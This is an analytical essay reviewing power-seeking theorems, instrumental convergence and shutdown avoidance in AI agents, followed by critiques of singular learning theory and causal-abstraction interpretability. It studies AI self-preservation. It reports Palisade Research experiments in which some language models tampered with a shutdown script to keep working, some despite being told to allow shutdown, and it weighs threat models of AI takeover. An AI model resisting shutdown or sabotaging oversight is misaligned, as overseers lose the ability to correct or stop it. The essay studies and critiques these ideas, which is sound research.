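The gap between the world model and the world also remains, though developers can sometimes choose tasks that keep it small. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest DNA synthesizers that provably cannot make certain pathogens. A proof could completely cover checking a requested sequence against a list of prohibited sequences, because the check only compares strings of letters. Guaranteeing that the machine will never make anything dangerous would require a theory of which sequences are dangerous, and biologists don't have one. The narrower guarantee is still useful as long as someone keeps the list up to date and nobody assumes it covers every dangerous sequence.

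## Do theorems about optimal agents say anything about trained ones?

Theorems about optimal policies aren't about any particular program or set of weights, so readers have to decide whether a trained model will behave similarly. The best-known examples are the power-seeking theorems, which make an older informal argument precise. An agent can't fetch coffee or make paperclips once it has been switched off, so almost any goal gives it a reason to stay on. Stephen Omohundro and the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that the same holds for gaining resources and other forms of power. Bostrom's instrumental convergence thesis is that some means are useful for so many ends that many intelligent agents will probably pursue them.

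Sceptics answered that this attributes human drives to machines. Turner, Smith and colleagues tried to clarify the dispute with a proof in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (2019; final version published 2021).

### Power, shuffled rewards and "most"

They work with Markov decision processes and define the power of a state s as

POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) · E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)],

where V* is the total discounted reward that an optimal policy earns starting from s, R(s) is the reward for being in s at the start, and the average runs over a distribution of possible reward functions. Subtracting R(s) removes a reward that the agent can no longer influence. The factor in front turns the total into an average per step, which stays finite as γ approaches 1.

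Suppose each state's reward is an independent draw between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. A state that the agent can never leave has power 1/2, the average of one draw. A state from which the agent can reach either of two states and stay there forever has power 2/3, the average of the larger of two draws. An action is power-seeking if it leads to states with more power, on average, than the alternative does.

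The theorems take an arbitrary reward function and consider every way of shuffling its values among the states. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) illustrates this with Pac-Man. If Pac-Man goes left, a ghost eats him, and if he goes right, he can reach a cherry or an apple. Suppose the reward is 10 for the ghost, 5 for the cherry and 0 for the apple, so that going left is optimal. Of the six ways to assign these values to the three outcomes, two put the 10 on the ghost, and the other four make it optimal to survive.

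The general argument applies when the futures available under one option, the larger, include a relabelled copy of those available under the other. Whenever a reward function favours the smaller option, swapping the labels produces one that favours the larger. Different functions produce different swapped versions, so at least as many reward functions favour the larger option as favour the smaller.

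"Most reward functions" means that, among all the shuffles of any reward function, at least as many make the larger option strictly better as make the smaller one strictly better. The two numbers may be equal, so "most" can mean only half. Each shuffle counts once, however likely anyone is to build an agent with that reward. Turner and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that some shuffles may be more likely than others in practice.

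The theorems model shutdown as a state that the agent can never leave. If an agent maximizes its average reward over the long run and has other states it can settle in, avoiding shutdown is optimal under more reward functions than shutting down is.

### From 90% to 45%

Suppose an agent cares only about which end state it reaches. Shutdown leads to one end state, while staying on lets the agent reach any of nine others. If we draw the ten rewards independently from the same continuous distribution, each end state is equally likely to be the best, so the optimal agent avoids shutdown in 90% of cases. Equivalently, of the 10! = 3,628,800 ways to assign ten different rewards to the end states, 9! = 362,880 put the highest on shutdown.

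The figure depends on how far ahead the agent looks. An agent that maximizes only its next reward compares the shutdown state with the one state it would enter next if it stayed on, so it avoids shutdown half the time.

The figure also depends on training. Suppose half of all training runs produce a reward that ranks shutdown best, and the other half produce a random reward as before. The agent then avoids shutdown in 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 90% = 45% of cases. If 99% of runs produced a reward that ranks shutdown best, the agent would avoid shutdown in only 0.9% of cases. The theorem is true in both scenarios, because nine out of ten shuffles of any of those rewards still favour staying on. But training does not pick a shuffle at random, so to forecast what a trained agent will do, we need to know how likely training is to produce each reward, and the theorem doesn't provide those probabilities.

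The real distribution could also push the figure above 90%. Developers train agents to get things done, and an agent that is off gets nothing done, so shutdown might rank best much less than a tenth of the time. Turner and colleagues recognise that designers usually try to specify a good reward function, but suspect it may be hard to find one that doesn't encourage harmful power-seeking. They may be right, but their proof doesn't address how hard it is to design such a reward function.

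### Which environments the theorems cover

A critic on an online forum complained that readers could not easily tell what the theorems prove. The main text has 22 numbered definitions, many of which build on earlier ones. The critic also said the theorems generally do not apply, or may not, when the environment involves chance or contains cycles, when the agent can take a reversible action, or when only the less powerful option leads to a cycle of a certain length.

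Turner and colleagues say that their theorems allow chance events, but concede that irregular randomness can make the required symmetry hard to satisfy. The symmetry requires one option to contain an exact copy of the other, including the probabilities. If a door on the left jams 1% of the time and the matching door on the right jams 2%, the copy is not exact.

The critic's point about reversible actions applies to the result about which action an agent takes first. If the agent can step left, step back and then go right, stepping left doesn't close off any options. The result about shutdown concerns where the agent finally settles and doesn't require actions to be irreversible, so it still covers a robot that can wander back and forth before anyone tries to switch it off.

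On the point about cycles, suppose going left means alternating between two states forever, and going right means settling permanently in one of 100 others. No relabelling turns an alternating pair into a single resting place, so the theorem doesn't apply. But going right is still optimal for most shuffles of the rewards. If the rewards are all different, the highest is on the right in 100 of every 102 shuffles, and the average of two lower rewards can't beat it. The critic's list therefore identifies limits on what the theorem proves, but an agent outside those limits may still behave as the theorem describes.

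Turner had already corrected one of his own interpretations in *Clarifying Power-Seeking and Instrumental Convergence*, a post from about the end of 2019, after Rohin Shah and Vanessa Kosoy pointed out that he had read too much into one theorem in an earlier post. In an example Shah suggested, a student can go to college and then choose between two careers, or go to trade school for a third career and still have the option of attending college afterwards. Trade school gives the student more power, 3/4 compared with 2/3 under the uniform rewards above, because it keeps all three careers open. But two-thirds of the time the best career is one of the two that require college, and going to trade school first only delays it, so most optimal students choose college, the option with less power.

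Turner wrote that he knew of no error in the proofs, but that he had misinterpreted what they meant. Shah became a co-author of the published paper, which includes the counterexample in an appendix. The counterexample rules out any general theorem that optimal agents head for the most powerful states, though such agents may still tend to avoid shutdown.

### Reward is not the optimization target

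Turner's 2022 post "Reward is not the optimization target" raised the more basic problem that a trained policy may not aim at the training reward. As Turner and Tadepalli summarise it, reward changes how a network generalizes by adjusting it during training, but this does not ensure that the network will try to get reward in new situations.

For example, researchers trained an agent on CoinRun, a simple video game, and rewarded it for reaching a coin that was always at the end of the level. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and ran to the end. An optimal policy for the training reward would have fetched the coin, but the two policies would have behaved the same way throughout training.

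So even someone who knows the training reward exactly and can calculate its optimal policy may not know what the trained agent will do. *The Veto Variable* (2026) cites Turner's argument as a caution against inferring trained behaviour from optimal behaviour, and calls it an open question whether the most advanced AI systems internally represent shutdown as a cost. But the argument also applies to an agent rewarded for accepting shutdown, which may have learned something else that only looked like acceptance in training.

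### Dropping optimality

Turner and Tadepalli replaced optimality with a weaker condition. They consider any procedure that turns an adjustable setting, such as a reward function, into a choice. The procedure is retargetable from option A to option B if n shuffles each turn every setting that leads to A into one that leads to B, and no two shuffles ever produce the same setting. Settings that lead to B must then be at least n times as common as settings that lead to A. In the shutdown example, n is nine, so the theorem gives the 9-to-1 ratio. The earlier theorems guaranteed only that settings that lead to staying on are at least as common as settings that lead to shutdown.

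This covers many non-optimal procedures, including one that picks an end state at random, but not a procedure that always picks the same option whatever the setting.

Turner and Tadepalli applied the theorem to learning in Montezuma's Revenge, a video game in which the player collects items in rooms full of traps. They considered rewards that depend on which items the agent has collected. DQN, an algorithm that learns by trial and error, explores too poorly to train a policy that leaves the first room under any of these rewards, so it is not retargetable in the way the theorem requires. An algorithm that explored better would be retargetable, and they speculate that more capable algorithms generally are more so. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), Turner's dissertation, describes this work as extending the theory to "learned, real-world policies". That description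 seems too strong, because the work consists of a general theorem and a partly informal analysis of one game.

The new assumption is that when someone shuffles the reward, the agent's behaviour changes to match. This is plausible for a good learning algorithm, since developers want to be able to train it for different tasks. It is less clear for a language model, which picks up many habits from human text before reward training begins.

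The same theorem can give opposite predictions depending on what we shuffle. In another of Turner and Tadepalli's examples, the player has five possible first moves. Suppose that four are fatal and only climbing down a ladder is safe. If we shuffle rewards among final outcomes, most shuffles favour the ladder, because survival leads to many more outcomes. But if an agent just takes the move with the highest immediate reward, and we shuffle rewards among the five moves, it dies in 80% of cases. Turner and Tadepalli consider this second kind of retargeting less worrying, but also less useful to developers. We would need measurements to find out which kind a real training process has.

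### Goals that fit the training data

Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, made training part of the theorem. They assume that an agent learns a goal, which they represent as a reward function that may differ from the one used in training. The training-compatible goals are the reward functions for which the agent's behaviour in training was optimal. In CoinRun, these include rewards for reaching the coin and rewards for reaching the end of the level.

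The agent then enters a new situation where it can either shut down or carry on. Training does not constrain the rewards of states the agent has never visited, so shuffling those rewards always gives another goal compatible with training. If shutdown is optimal under some goal, swapping the shutdown state's reward with that of a state the agent can revisit forever makes carrying on optimal. If there are n such revisitable states, avoiding shutdown is optimal under at least n/(n + 1) of the goals produced by shuffling. With nine, that is 90% again.

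Krakovna and Kramar list six simplifying assumptions and ask others to relax them and to study how likely they are to hold:

- The agent learns a goal.
- The learned goal is a random choice from the training-compatible set.
- There are finitely many states and actions.
- No reward is negative.
- The agent gives enough weight to future rewards.
- No state seen in training is reachable from the new situation.

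The conclusion depends heavily on the assumption about negative rewards. In the model, an agent collects the reward for shutdown only once, but it can collect another state's reward on every visit. If γ is 0.99 and the agent can move at once to any of nine states and stay there, each state is worth 100 times its reward. When rewards are uniform between 0 and 1, shutdown is best only if its reward is at least 100 times each of the others, which has a probability of about 10⁻¹⁹. When rewards are uniform between −1 and 0, the agent receives a negative reward at every step until it shuts down, so it shuts itself down about 96% of the time.

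Turner and colleagues avoid this problem because their agent keeps receiving the shutdown state's reward forever, so adding a constant to every reward doesn't change which policies are optimal. Neither convention comes from observing AI systems. It isn't clear what it would mean for a real system to receive reward after it has stopped running.

The final assumption limits how much training can affect the result, because training has no influence on the rewards that matter if the agent can't reach any state it saw in training. For this part of the environment, the theorem is similar to the original one with random rewards. The theorem also requires that shutdown lead to a state the agent never saw in training. Developers who regularly shut an agent down during training would break that condition. Their agent might or might not accept shutdown, but the theorem would no longer apply.

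Choosing the goal at random again leaves out the distribution of goals that training produces, since real training may favour some goals over others that fit the data equally well. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) gives an informal reason to expect training to favour power-seeking. It argues that a policy with a misaligned goal would behave well while it expected supervisors to penalize bad behaviour, so it would earn high reward and training would reinforce its goal. The theorems need an argument of this kind about the distribution, but nobody has proved this one.

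### Random goals without a reward function

Philosophers have examined the same question with fewer assumptions about the environment. Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, supposes that an agent's basic desires are random and asks which choices instrumental rationality then favours. He finds biases towards leaving less to chance, preserving one's desires, and keeping more choices open for later, but none towards the other means on Bostrom's list. He concludes that his results support Bostrom's fears only weakly at best. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, by Helena Ward, Jen Semler and a co-author, disputes the bias towards preserving desires, arguing that instrumental rationality doesn't require an agent to preserve its goals.

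*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) is more sympathetic to the idea that agents seek power. It uses decision trees, in which an agent makes a finite series of choices, interspersed with chance events, and each path ends in an outcome. The agent maximizes expected utility under a random utility function. Swapping two outcomes' utilities leaves the function equally likely, every range of functions has some chance of occurring, and the agent is almost certain to prefer some outcomes to others. Unlike the earlier theorems, this setup doesn't require the agent to add up discounted rewards over time.

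Each strategy gives a lottery, meaning a probability for each outcome. Tarsney compares positions by the lotteries that they make available:

| Why position A gives more power than position B | What an agent with random goals does |
|---|---|
| A offers every lottery that B offers, and others | Is more likely to choose A, but not certain to |
| A extends the range of B's lotteries in every direction | Chooses A with probability 1 |
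| A offers a relabelled copy of B's lotteries, and others | Is at least as likely to choose A, but possibly no more likely |

Survival roughly fits the first row. A destroyed agent has only the lottery that follows from doing nothing, and a surviving agent can usually get almost the same lottery by doing nothing. Free information fits too, because an agent can always ignore it.

The last row is closest to the method of Turner and colleagues, and an example from Tarsney shows how it can fail to favour the more powerful position. Going up gives three outcomes with probabilities (1/2, 1/3, 1/6). Going down offers a choice between (1/3, 1/2, 1/6) and (1/6, 2/3, 1/6). The first of these lotteries is the upper one with the first two probabilities swapped, and the second is an extra option. An agent goes up if it prefers the first outcome to the second, and down if it has the opposite preference.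 The two preferences are equally likely, so half of agents go down whether or not the extra lottery is available.

Tarsney acknowledges that real choices nearly always involve trade-offs, so one position rarely includes everything another offers. He also proves that no convergent goal can rank all of an agent's options. To predict the agent's choice in the remaining cases, we need to know something about what it wants. But he worries about agents with a good chance of absolute or near-absolute power, whose choices are easier to predict from instrumental convergence.

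His assumptions about utility are meant to represent ignorance of an agent's goals. That is reasonable for a future system we know nothing about. But developers know quite a lot about the data, rewards and behaviour of a model they have trained, so a forecast that ignores this evidence is probably not the best available.

### From an incentive to a catastrophe

Even a perfect theorem about shutdown would be far from enough to show that AI will take over the world. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) separates three claims that people often conflate. Goal realization is the claim that power would help agents achieve a wide range of goals. Goal pursuit is the claim that a wide range of agents are likely to seek power. Catastrophic goal pursuit is the claim that they are likely to seek so much power that succeeding would permanently disempower humanity. Money would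 help Thorstad achieve many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law.

An earlier paper, *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (Thorstad 2024), makes five objections to the theorems. One, premise shifting, is that the theorems prove a different claim from the one the argument for catastrophe needs. Turner and colleagues argue that optimal agents tend to avoid shutdown, and then conjecture that far-sighted ones tend to accumulate resources at everyone else's expense. But an agent may want to keep its options open without wanting to disempower anyone. Thorstad cites Gallow's point that disempowering humans could even close off options, by leaving the agent with fewer others to interact with. The premise-shifting objection seems correct, and Turner and colleagues say they haven't proved that superintelligent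 AI will seek power.

A second objection, designer neutrality, is that the theorems assume almost nothing about the people who design the agent. In a later paper, Thorstad doubts that anyone can derive a strong conclusion about AI systems from so few assumptions about what they are and what they want. He thinks researchers should say how the system works, how it learns and what environment it trains in, and define the kind of power they are worried about. Krakovna and Kramar had already done some of this by describing a training process, although they assume that it leaves the agent's goals in new situations to chance.

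His objections about wisdom and morality are less convincing. The "wise fool" objection is that the theorems use simple reinforcement learning to model an agent clever enough to overpower humanity. But an optimal policy describes the agent's behaviour, however complex the thinking behind it. The amorality objection is that the theorems leave out moral understanding and motivation. But if the agent cares about morality, the reward function can represent that, and the question is again how likely such a reward is.

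Thorstad's later paper supports the point about moral understanding with an experiment on the chatbot GPT-4o. He told it to imagine being a superintelligent computer with the sole aim of curing cancer as quickly as possible, and asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up its research. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons. This is decent evidence that chatbots can recognise a terrible plan when someone describes it, but weaker evidence about what an agent would do over a long task in which nobody pointed out the moral problem.

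The remaining objection is that a threat must be hard to fix. To illustrate this, the later paper replaces the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states that the agent can never leave. In our example, replacing the one shutdown state with 81 dream states gives 90 end states in total. An agent with independent random rewards would then enter Dreamland in 81/90, or 90%, of cases, so adding harmless states reverses the prediction.

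A defender could reply that the 81 states should count as one, because no sensible agent would care which sheep it was counting. Thorstad has some sympathy with this, but points out that it gives up the method of counting states. If we merge the dream states because agents would value them similarly, we also need to know which of the nine states outside Dreamland agents would value similarly. This seems to be the strongest objection to using the theorems as forecasts. Critics of natural abstractions had a similar complaint about dividing the world into variables. Tarsney's strictest comparisons avoid the reversal by making no prediction if an agent that stays on can't reach the dream states. In that case, neither position includes the other's lotteries, so the comparisons don't apply.

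The later paper also argues that shuffled values are irrelevant to what a particular agent does. Suppose someone values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping these values would turn the person into a robber, but that doesn't mean the person could easily have become one. If blackmail and murder are added to the options, most shuffles of the values favour a crime, but the person is no more likely to commit one.

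Turner and Tadepalli have a partial answer. They suspect that training with different rewards would give agents different internal goals. If so, some shuffles are real alternatives that a developer might produce by accident. A small mistake in specifying a task could produce such a shuffle, but it is much less plausible that developers would accidentally make an agent value harming people as highly as they wanted it to value helping them.

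### Does shutdown resistance confirm the theorems?

In 2025 Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies risks from AI, gave language models a series of simple maths problems and warned them that the computer might shut down before they finished. Some models interfered with the shutdown script so that they could continue, and some did so even when told to allow the shutdown. Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind suggested that the models were confused by conflicting instructions to finish the problems and to allow the shutdown. When the two researchers made clear that shutdown took priority, the models they tested complied. Palisade also reported that resistance depended on how clear and strong the instruction to allow shutdown was.

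These experiments don't confirm the theorems under either interpretation. If the models misjudged which instruction mattered more, their behaviour shows a problem with following instructions and is little evidence about power. If they resisted because shutdown would have stopped them from finishing, that supports the informal argument about fetching coffee, but only for one known task, whereas the theorems involve counting over many possible rewards. When we already know what an agent is trying to do, we can work out directly whether shutdown would get in the way.

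If shutdown is one of ten end states, an agent that picks among them at random will avoid it 90% of the time, just like an optimal agent with random rewards. Counting how often agents avoid shutdown therefore can't distinguish the two. A better test would be to train many agents in the same environment, shuffle the rewards for each one, and check whether each agent chooses the end state with the highest reward. The random agent would fail this test, which makes it a useful null baseline. Researchers could also vary the number of end states an agent can reach by staying on. If the rewards are random and the agents learn them well, the share that avoid shutdown should rise from 50% with one such state to 90% with nine and 99% with 99.

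This experiment would be practical in a small simulated world but much harder with a large language model, because researchers would have to repeat an expensive part of the model's training many times with different rewards. It would also test only how training responds to randomly chosen rewards. To predict whether a company's next model will resist shutdown, researchers would still need to know which goals the company's own training tends to produce.

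## Which experiments show that a theory describes a trained network?

Nobody could have told from the CoinRun agent's behaviour in training whether it had learned to seek the coin or the end of the level. A theory of what happens inside networks might help in such cases, and researchers have tested two candidates. Sumio Watanabe's singular learning theory describes which parameter settings a learner will favour among the many that fit the data. Causal abstraction defines what it means for a network to carry out a particular algorithm and provides a procedure for checking whether it does.

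Although few people dispute the mathematics of either programme, there is disagreement about which experiments count as confirmation, because some impressive results look much the same on a network where the theory should fail.

### Free energy and the learning coefficient

Large networks contain a lot of redundancy. For example, if a network uses only the product of two weights, doubling one and halving the other leaves its behaviour unchanged. Statisticians call models with this kind of redundancy singular. The standard formulas for a model's complexity, which count parameters, don't work for singular models.

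Singular learning theory is about a Bayesian learner, which starts with a probability for every parameter setting (the prior) and raises the probability of settings that predict the data well. The updated probabilities are the posterior. After n examples, the posterior probability of a region is proportional to the total of e^(−nL(w)) over all the settings w in it, weighted by the prior, where L(w) is the average loss per example. The free energy F is minus the natural logarithm of this total, so the learner favours regions with low free energy. Around a setting w* where the loss has a minimum, and for large n,

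F ≈ n L(w*) + λ ln n.

The first term rewards a good fit and λ ln n penalizes complexity. *The Local Learning Coefficient* (Lau, Furman and colleagues, 2023) extended Watanabe's λ from a whole model to a single minimum. λ is half the number of parameters in a regular model, which has no redundant parameters, but it can be much smaller in a singular model.

λ measures how fast the set of nearly optimal settings shrinks as we demand a better fit. In simple cases, the volume of settings with a loss within ε of the minimum is proportional to ε^λ. Take a model with one parameter w and a loss of w². The loss is below ε when w is between −√ε and √ε, an interval of length 2ε^(1/2), so λ is 1/2. If the loss is w⁴, the interval has length 2ε^(1/4), so λ is 1/4. For an ε of 0.0001, the lengths are 0.02 and 0.2.

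With one million examples, ln n is about 13.8, so the difference of 1/4 in λ amounts to about 3.5 nats. If the two minima are otherwise alike, the flatter one has about 32 times as much posterior weight. But this advantage disappears if the other minimum's loss is lower by only 3.5 millionths of a nat per example.

The favoured solution can change as data accumulate, because the fit term grows faster than the complexity term. Suppose solution B's loss is 0.001 nats lower than solution A's, but its λ is higher by 10. The posterior favours A until there are about 117,000 examples and B after that. An experiment could refute a prediction like this, of a switch at a particular point.

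### How training departs from the theory

Watanabe's theorems assume that the examples are independent, that the loss is a very smooth function of the parameters, and that there are enough examples for the approximation to hold. They also assume a Bayesian posterior, which no developer computes for a large network. Gradient descent starts from one random setting of the parameters and repeatedly adjusts it to reduce the loss on small batches of data, until someone stops it. It never compares all the settings, so it could end up in a region with very little posterior probability.

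People who know the theory well disagree about how much the difference between gradient descent and Bayesian sampling matters. Skalse (2023), in *my criticism of singular learning theory*, considers it a minor problem because experiments have found that the two behave quite similarly. A commenter on the post thought the difference was much more important than many people realize, and pointed out that networks trained on modular addition sometimes memorize their examples even when a general solution is available. Skalse answered that a Bayesian posterior also gives memorizing solutions some weight, so they should sometimes appear, and asked whether they appear more often than the theory predicts. That is the right question, and researchers could answer it for small networks by training many copies and counting how many memorize.

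The assumption of large n is harder to defend for language models. *SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning* says that the formula becomes exact for a fixed network as the data grow without limit, but that for any finite amount of data the error may be very large, perhaps exponentially large in something like the number of parameters. A defender of the theory replied to Skalse that how good the approximation is must be tested empirically, and that the free energy formula had worked surprisingly well at fairly low n in a small model.

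Skalse gives an example in which smoothness also matters. A model has two parameters, x and y, and its loss is the smaller of |x| and |y|. The loss is zero along both axes, which form two valleys that cross at the origin. The theory's supporters hope that such crossings will dominate the posterior, because they could then understand a network by studying a limited number of special points. If every point with x and y between −1 and 1 is equally likely beforehand, the square within 0.1 of the origin in each direction gets about 10% of the posterior, however many examples arrive. With the smooth loss x²y², which has the same two valleys, the crossing eventually dominates, but the same small square gets only about 42% of the posterior after a million examples and 69% after a trillion. Many networks have kinks in their loss because they use ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs.

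### Checking the estimator where the answer is known

Nobody can calculate the free energy of a large network directly, so Lau and colleagues estimate λ by disturbing the trained parameters. They run a noisy form of gradient descent that starts at w* and has a weak pull back towards it, and record the average loss along the way. Their estimate is

(n / ln n) × (average loss nearby − loss at w*).

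This gives the right answer in the one-parameter examples. If the noise makes the probability of w proportional to e^(−(n/ln n)w²), the average of (n/ln n)w² is exactly 1/2. Replacing w² with w⁴ in both expressions gives an average of 1/4.

The true learning coefficient λ of a real network is usually unknown, so estimates can't be checked against it. Deep linear networks are an exception. They multiply their input by one matrix after another with no other operation in between, so they can compute only what a single matrix could. Their parameters are still highly redundant, and the mathematician Miki Aoyagi worked out their exact learning coefficients. Lau and colleagues compared their estimates with Aoyagi's values for networks of up to 100 million parameters. The two agreed closely, whether the researchers started from a true minimum or from one that gradient descent had found.

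This was a demanding test because several approximations separate the estimator from the theory, and any of them could have made the estimates wrong. It shows that the estimator measures λ in these networks, but not that training favours solutions with a low λ. Linear networks also lack the non-linear units that make real networks useful. Researchers may soon be able to test networks closer to real ones. *Singular leaning coefficients and efficiency in learning theory* (2025) extends the theoretical analysis to three-layer networks with ReLU units. *Estimation of the Learning Coefficient Using Empirical Loss* (2025) proposes another estimator and lists several singular models with known coefficients, which would allow a direct comparison of the two methods.

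Lau and colleagues also applied their estimator to ResNet18, an image classifier, which they trained many times with different settings. Higher learning rates, smaller batches and more momentum were each associated with a lower estimated λ and higher test accuracy. Training loss reached zero in most of these runs, so it could not have distinguished them. But nobody knows the true λ of a ResNet, and the researchers accept that their estimates are useful only for comparing similar models.

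The pattern fits the theory but isn't strong evidence for it. People have long suspected that networks generalize better when they settle in broad, flat parts of the loss, and the estimate resembles older measures of flatness. If an older measure ranks the same networks equally well, the experiment supports the general idea about flatness without specifically supporting Watanabe's formula.

Some experiments follow a network through training. According to Lau and colleagues, one study of a toy model found that the loss fell in steps as λ rose in steps, as expected if the network repeatedly became less simple but fit the data better. Liam Carroll describes a 2024 study in which he and his co-authors probed the local geometry of the loss in transformers. They found that in-context learning, the ability to learn from examples in the prompt, developed in distinct stages. Their method could find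 these stages without being tailored to a particular model or dataset. If it also works on much larger models, developers might notice that a model is acquiring an ability before they think to test for it, which would be useful even if the theory never explains generalization.

### Does the theory explain generalization?

Skalse's criticism is about generalization. A network with 500,000 parameters can learn from 50,000 images of handwritten digits and then do well on new ones. It could also have memorized random labels for the same images, so something must bias it towards functions that generalize. Posts with titles like "Why Neural Networks obey Occam's Razor" had suggested that singular learning theory explains this bias. Their argument is that the posterior favours a low λ, a low λ means a simple function, and simple functions generalize.

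Skalse denies that a low λ has to mean a simple function. His counterexample is a learner that fits polynomials of the form

f(x) = θ₁x⁴ + θ₂θ₃x³ + θ₄θ₅θ₆x² + θ₇θ₈θ₉θ₁₀x + θ₁₁θ₁₂θ₁₃θ₁₄θ₁₅

to a single data point, f(1) = 1. The constant function f(x) = 1 fits and is intuitively the simplest, but Skalse claims that f(x) = x⁴ has the lowest λ, because more parameters can vary there without changing the function.

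A commenter disputed the ranking, and it does seem wrong for λ itself. With that one data point, the loss depends only on f(1). Near either solution, the loss rises quadratically in one direction and stays flat in the others, so λ is 1/2 for both. But Skalse's argument doesn't need this example. The theory allows a learner whose output moves away from a simple function in proportion to w, and away from a complicated one in proportion to w². Under squared error, the losses are w² and w⁴, so with a million examples the complicated function gets the 3.5-nat advantage.

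Daniel Murfet, one of the researchers behind the estimator, replied that people treat two questions as one. The first is how a model with too many parameters can generalize at all, and he thought the theory came close to explaining this, subject to doubts about infinite data and gradient descent. The second is why neural networks in particular generalize so well on real data, which he thought existing results were far from explaining. Skalse said that this was exactly his criticism. Murfet also conceded that introductory posts had led readers to believe more than the theory supports. He now thought the theory was mainly useful for understanding abrupt changes during training, and Skalse agreed that it might help there.

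A professor at the University of Amsterdam objected that Skalse went too far in saying that the theory doesn't explain generalization. Watanabe proved that a Bayesian learner's expected error on new data, measured as a divergence from the true distribution, is about λ/n for large n. If λ is 1,000 and there are a million examples, the error is about 0.001 nats. This is a real theorem about generalization, but we have to know λ to use it, and the theorem gives no reason to expect a low λ for a neural network trained on photographs or text.

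One of the replies did suggest a reason. Suppose a network with three hidden neurons generated the data, and we fit them with a network that has four. The spare neuron can duplicate one of the others and split its output weight with it in any proportion, or it can have an output weight of zero, which leaves its input weights free to take any values. This freedom lowers λ. If the data had needed four neurons, there would be no spare, and λ would be higher. So neural networks should learn data more easily when a smaller network could have produced them. Skalse thought the argument could probably become a proof if we assume that the real world resembles the output of small networks. That assumption is plausible, but no theorem about learning can establish it.

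Skalse's own explanation has a similar gap. He argues that the map from parameters to functions is biased towards simple functions, so a random setting of the parameters will probably compute something simple. Another commenter pointed out that, by a general argument from information theory, very complicated functions get little weight under any simple map, including the maps of models that generalize badly. So neither account explains what makes neural networks better than other models with as many parameters.

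### Swapping a network's internal states

Causal abstraction is more direct because researchers intervene on a particular network and see what it does. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) presents the theory as a common language for research on the inner workings of networks. The paper says this research must avoid "just-so" stories divorced from what happens inside the model.

A task from *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the procedure. The network receives four items and must output yes if the first pair and the last pair both match or both don't, and no otherwise. An obvious algorithm checks whether each pair matches, then whether the two results agree. To test whether the network works this way, a researcher runs it on an input such as A A B B, for which the answer is yes. The researcher then runs it on A C B B and copies the part of its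 internal state that supposedly records whether the first pair matches into the run on A A B B. If the network uses the algorithm, its answer should change to no. The interchange intervention accuracy is the share of such swaps after which the network gives the answer the algorithm would give.

It is hard to know which part of the internal state to copy, because the record might occupy a single neuron or be spread over many. Researchers therefore apply an alignment map (the name is unrelated to AI alignment), a reversible transformation that rearranges the internal state so that each of the algorithm's variables has its own place. They swap the values there and transform back. They usually train the map so that the swaps give the right answers as often as possible, so the experiment partly measures how well the map produces the desired result.

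Most researchers allow only linear maps, which amount to rotating or reflecting the internal state. The definition of causal abstraction doesn't require linearity, and there is growing evidence that networks store some information non-linearly. Sutter and colleagues examined what happens when any map is allowed.

They proved that any algorithm for a task then fits any network that solves the task, provided that the possible inputs can be listed, no layer loses information about the input, every layer can still lead to every output, and the network has enough room to hold the algorithm's variables in the right order. The assumption about lost information is crucial. If an internal state determines the input, a sufficiently flexible map can compute from that state any value the algorithm would have computed. It can also send each combination of swapped values to an internal state that produces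 the required answer, so the map performs the computation that the researcher attributes to the network.

This map, like the bad policy in catastrophic Goodhart, might exist without training finding it. Sutter and colleagues therefore trained flexible maps to see how well they performed.

### Perfect scores on untrained networks

The theorem assumes that the network solves its task, so it doesn't cover the experiments on untrained networks. On the matching task, the most flexible maps reached over 80% accuracy with a small network with random weights. In the trained network, linear maps did much worse at the third layer than at earlier ones. This would normally suggest that the third layer no longer held the intermediate results in an accessible form, but the difference between layers disappeared with flexible maps.

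Sutter and colleagues also used sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", which a language model should continue with "Juana". The proposed algorithm has one internal variable, which records whether the names appear in the order ABAB or ABBA. They tested Pythia models with 31 million to 410 million parameters, and only the two largest learned the task. Flexible maps fitted the algorithm to models of every size, and scored 100% even on models with random weights. The 410-million-parameter model began to do the task around training step 3,000, but one flexible map scored nearly 100% both before training began and throughout it.

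An untrained model contains no algorithm for finding the recipient of a mango, yet it gets a perfect score with a flexible map. A perfect score with such a map is therefore no evidence that a trained model uses the algorithm.

This doesn't discredit causal abstraction as most people practise it. Linear maps scored close to 100% only on the fully trained 410-million-parameter model, and their scores during training rose roughly in step with the model's ability. When Sutter and colleagues trained a flexible map on sentences with one set of names and tested it on sentences with different names, its accuracy was low. A map that had found how the model tracks word order should work for any names, so this one had probably memorized facts about particular names. Flexible maps also didn't fit every algorithm in practice. Every kind of map stayed at around 50% for an algorithm that copies the first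 item and works out the rest later, although the researchers suspect that a larger map would have succeeded.

Still, linear maps only partly solve the problem. Their scores were sometimes higher than the model's own accuracy on the task, which suggests that they too can learn part of it. Even a linear map can have many adjustable quantities. A rotation of 16 numbers has 120, and a rotation of 1,000 numbers has 499,500. Researchers who use only linear maps will miss whatever the network stores non-linearly, but they can't trust a high score if they allow flexible maps. Sutter and colleagues know of no principled way to choose between accuracy and simplicity, and recommend deciding case by case.

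Researchers had the same argument some years ago about probes, which are small models trained to read information from a network's internal state. One proposal was to measure how well a probe could memorize arbitrary labels and discount its score accordingly. A similar discount would help here. If a map scores 95% on a trained network and 90% on an untrained one, only the five-point difference could be due to training.

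### Interpretable features in random transformers

The same problem affects sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns to rebuild another network's internal activity as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. Researchers hope that each direction stands for one concept, such as legal language or DNA sequences. To check this at scale, they ask a language model to describe what the passages that activate a direction have in common. They then score how well the description predicts where else the direction is active, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

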